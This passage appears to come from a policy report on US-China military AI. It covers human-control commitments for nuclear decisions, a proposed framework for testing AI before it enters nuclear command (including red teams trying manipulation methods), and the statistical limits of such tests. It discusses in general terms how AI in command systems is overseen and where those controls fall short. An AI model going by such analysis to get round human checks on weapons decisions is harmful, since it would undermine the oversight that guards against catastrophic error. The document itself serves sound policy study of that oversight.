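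Even if Washington called promptly to deny ordering an intrusion by American AI agents, Beijing might not believe it. The denial would be more convincing if the company stopped the agents while Chinese technicians watched the traffic end, or if American officials shared the addresses of the machines involved. Both governments may hesitate to share such details because they could expose how each watches the other. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information.

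### Commitments to human control

Some of the clearest promises about military AI concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. China published nearly the same words. The leaders did not sign a treaty, define human control or agree on inspections.

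The Trump administration has claimed a broader agreement. On 20 November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover thousands of ordinary targeting decisions that the second would not.

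The Chinese account says only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, and does not report an agreement about military decisions. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared on 20 November. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but his wording binds neither government. The day before, Trump, Xi and Putin had also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

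According to the Federation of American Scientists, all of the five main nuclear powers except Russia have said that humans should control nuclear decisions. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the possible risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called for human control and oversight of such systems. Nearly 120 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained and fewer than ten voted against. Those against included the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding, so its main value is as a record of what most governments want.

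Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal year 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that prove an order is genuine and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The section sets no penalty and requires no test. A stricter bill introduced in 2023 would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

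If every government keeps these commitments, no software fault can launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. Authenticating orders also protects against an intruder who forges one. But governments cannot easily check whether a rival has kept its commitments, and in a crisis they may assume it has broken them.

Rules on human control protect the steps after a president decides much better than the steps before. Suppose software misreads satellite data, a language model turns the result into a confident summary, and a general reads the summary to the president. The president orders a strike, officers authenticate the order, and people carry it out. A human made the decision and humans took every step to execute it, so they followed the rules even though the attack they were responding to never happened.

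The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy went further than the statement with Xi by promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions. The word "informing" extends the rule to warning and advice, an important improvement. But the policy doesn't specify what that human must be able to see, so an officer who can only approve or reject an AI summary would count as in the loop, even with little basis for rejecting it.

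A stronger rule would specify what evidence the officer must have. It could require access to at least one sensor feed that no AI model had processed, and a clear statement of any AI used in the warning. Without this evidence, neither a second kind of sensor nor Torges's second approver adds much, because the sensor's data and the approver's information may both come through the same AI summary. The rule would slow some warnings, and governments would probably keep its details secret. An inspector inside the government could still check compliance, much more easily than whether a president had exercised meaningful control.

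### Testing AI before it enters nuclear command

Participants in the February 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where AI should enter nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard risk assessment to fill this gap. Defence officials, Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write it, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, would apply it. DARPA and CDAO would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees decisions about modernising the arsenal.

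The assessment would measure how often a model invents false information when given data similar to what it would process in service. It would test models together with their operators, including operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Attack teams would also try known methods of manipulating AI, to see how the software and the people responded. The proposal has a great advantage over a promise of human control because it tests directly for false information and manipulation. Testing tired officers is especially sensible, since an alarm could come in the middle of the night, as one did at 2:25 a.m. in June 1980.

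Tests cannot show that very rare failures are absent, however. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate $q$ that remains reasonably consistent with this result satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 0.05 means that a system with this failure rate would still have a one in twenty chance of passing every test. Showing that a warning system fails less than once in 100,000 cases would therefore take about 300,000 tests without a failure. A centre that ran 30 tests a day with human operators would need 27 years. Software alone can run simulated cases much faster, but thousands of variations on one simulation are not independent tests. The framework could find common faults and compare designs, but it could not justify removing the separate sensors and human checks that catch rare faults.

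Under the memo, CDAO and Strategic Command would both judge projects that they may want to succeed, though neither is necessarily biased. CDAO already handles AI testing for the Pentagon, so it has relevant staff, but it also promotes AI and has moved its own services onto GenAI.mil. Strategic Command has said it wants AI to help officers advise the president. The memo does not set a pass mark or give anyone the power to stop a project that fails. An outside reviewer such as GAO, with access to the secret results, would make the assessment more credible, and Congress could withhold money until a system passed.

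Its focus may also be too narrow. Much of its discussion of technical risk concerns generative AI, which produces text and images, though workshop participants were unsure whether the United States was even considering generative AI for nuclear command. Older software that sorts sensor data can fail in ways that don't involve made-up text. The proposed tests also look mainly at one system and its operators. They could miss a supplier, database or power source that several approved systems share, so each system might pass its own assessment and all of them still fail together. The assessment would not cover intelligence tools outside nuclear command, although a false report from one of them could reach the president.

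The workshop also recommended comparing each AI project with ways of getting the same benefit without AI, a test the memo omits. If the aim is to give a president more time, one alternative to a faster warning model is a decision not to launch before the first explosions. A review that compared only AI models would exclude that option.
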